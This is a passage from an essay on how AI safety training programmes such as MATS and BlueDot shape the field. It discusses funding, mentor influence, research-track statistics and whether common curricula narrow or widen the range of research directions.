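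Money affects the choice as well. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of fellows MATS could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot, CEA and many university groups. If its staff misjudge a research area, the error can affect what people read in their first course, which fellowships they can join and who pays them afterwards.

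Some individual mentors have a lot of influence. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, had worked with about 60 MATS fellows by the time MATS recruited for summer 2026, equivalent to about 13% of the 446 people the programme had trained. Another large group of mentors, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, presents dozens of possible projects in the first week. Fellows can suggest their own, but each project's main mentor is usually the person who proposed it.

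Whether shared programmes reduce variety depends on what fellows would otherwise have done. In winter 2023–24, 24% of participants said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Some in the first group may have given up an unusual idea to join a mentor's project, but those in the second added to the field even if they chose its most popular topic.

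The figures for summer 2026 are harder to compare, because MATS began to group research by method instead of subject. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 76% of applicants chose the empirical track, as did 85% of the 126 people who received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and many also chose theory or policy. The empirical track covers most experimental work on AI models, including control and evaluations, so the applicants who chose it could have a wide range of research interests. MATS announced additional tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations or do field-building when it opened applications for autumn 2026.

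### What a common programme can add

In Kitcher's story, the chemists all choose X-rays without anyone telling them to. People deciding separately can easily make the same choice because they have the same evidence and want the best chance of success. The people running a large programme can consider the whole group and reserve places for neglected approaches, as MATS did when it cut back on interpretability. A dozen small programmes, each picking the mentors it rated most highly, might have produced less variety.

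Shared readings also save time. Two researchers who both know what "scalable oversight" means can discuss whether a method works without first defining the term, and they can disagree more precisely. In Rosenstock and colleagues' largest simulations, the fully connected group reached its answer almost 100 times faster than the sparsely connected one. If the most important decisions about AI are only a few years away, researchers may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error to learn that quickly.

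Participants who learn the same vocabulary and the same standard case for worrying about AI can still argue for different responses to it. To keep that variety, an organiser could give everyone the same readings for the first few weeks and then let groups choose between technical research, governance and the strongest criticisms of both. Facilitators could also ask participants to write down their views before the discussion, so that the first confident speaker doesn't shape everyone else's initial views.

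Open online courses may also widen the field's intake. Someone whose university has no EA or AI safety group can take a course from BlueDot or CEA without moving or knowing anyone, while a campus reading group at Oxford or Harvard mostly reaches people who are already there. Providers could measure this by publishing where their participants studied and comparing it with where later fellowship winners studied. If course participants come from a wide range of universities but fellows do not, the field narrows when fellows are selected.

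Fellowships take many people who haven't followed the usual route into the field. In Clay's data on nine programmes, almost nine in ten fellows had not done another fellowship before. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, and how many kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed barely predicted whether mentors shortlisted them. A reference from an AI safety organisation helped much more. People can therefore get in without the standard courses, but it is harder if they don't already know someone in the field.
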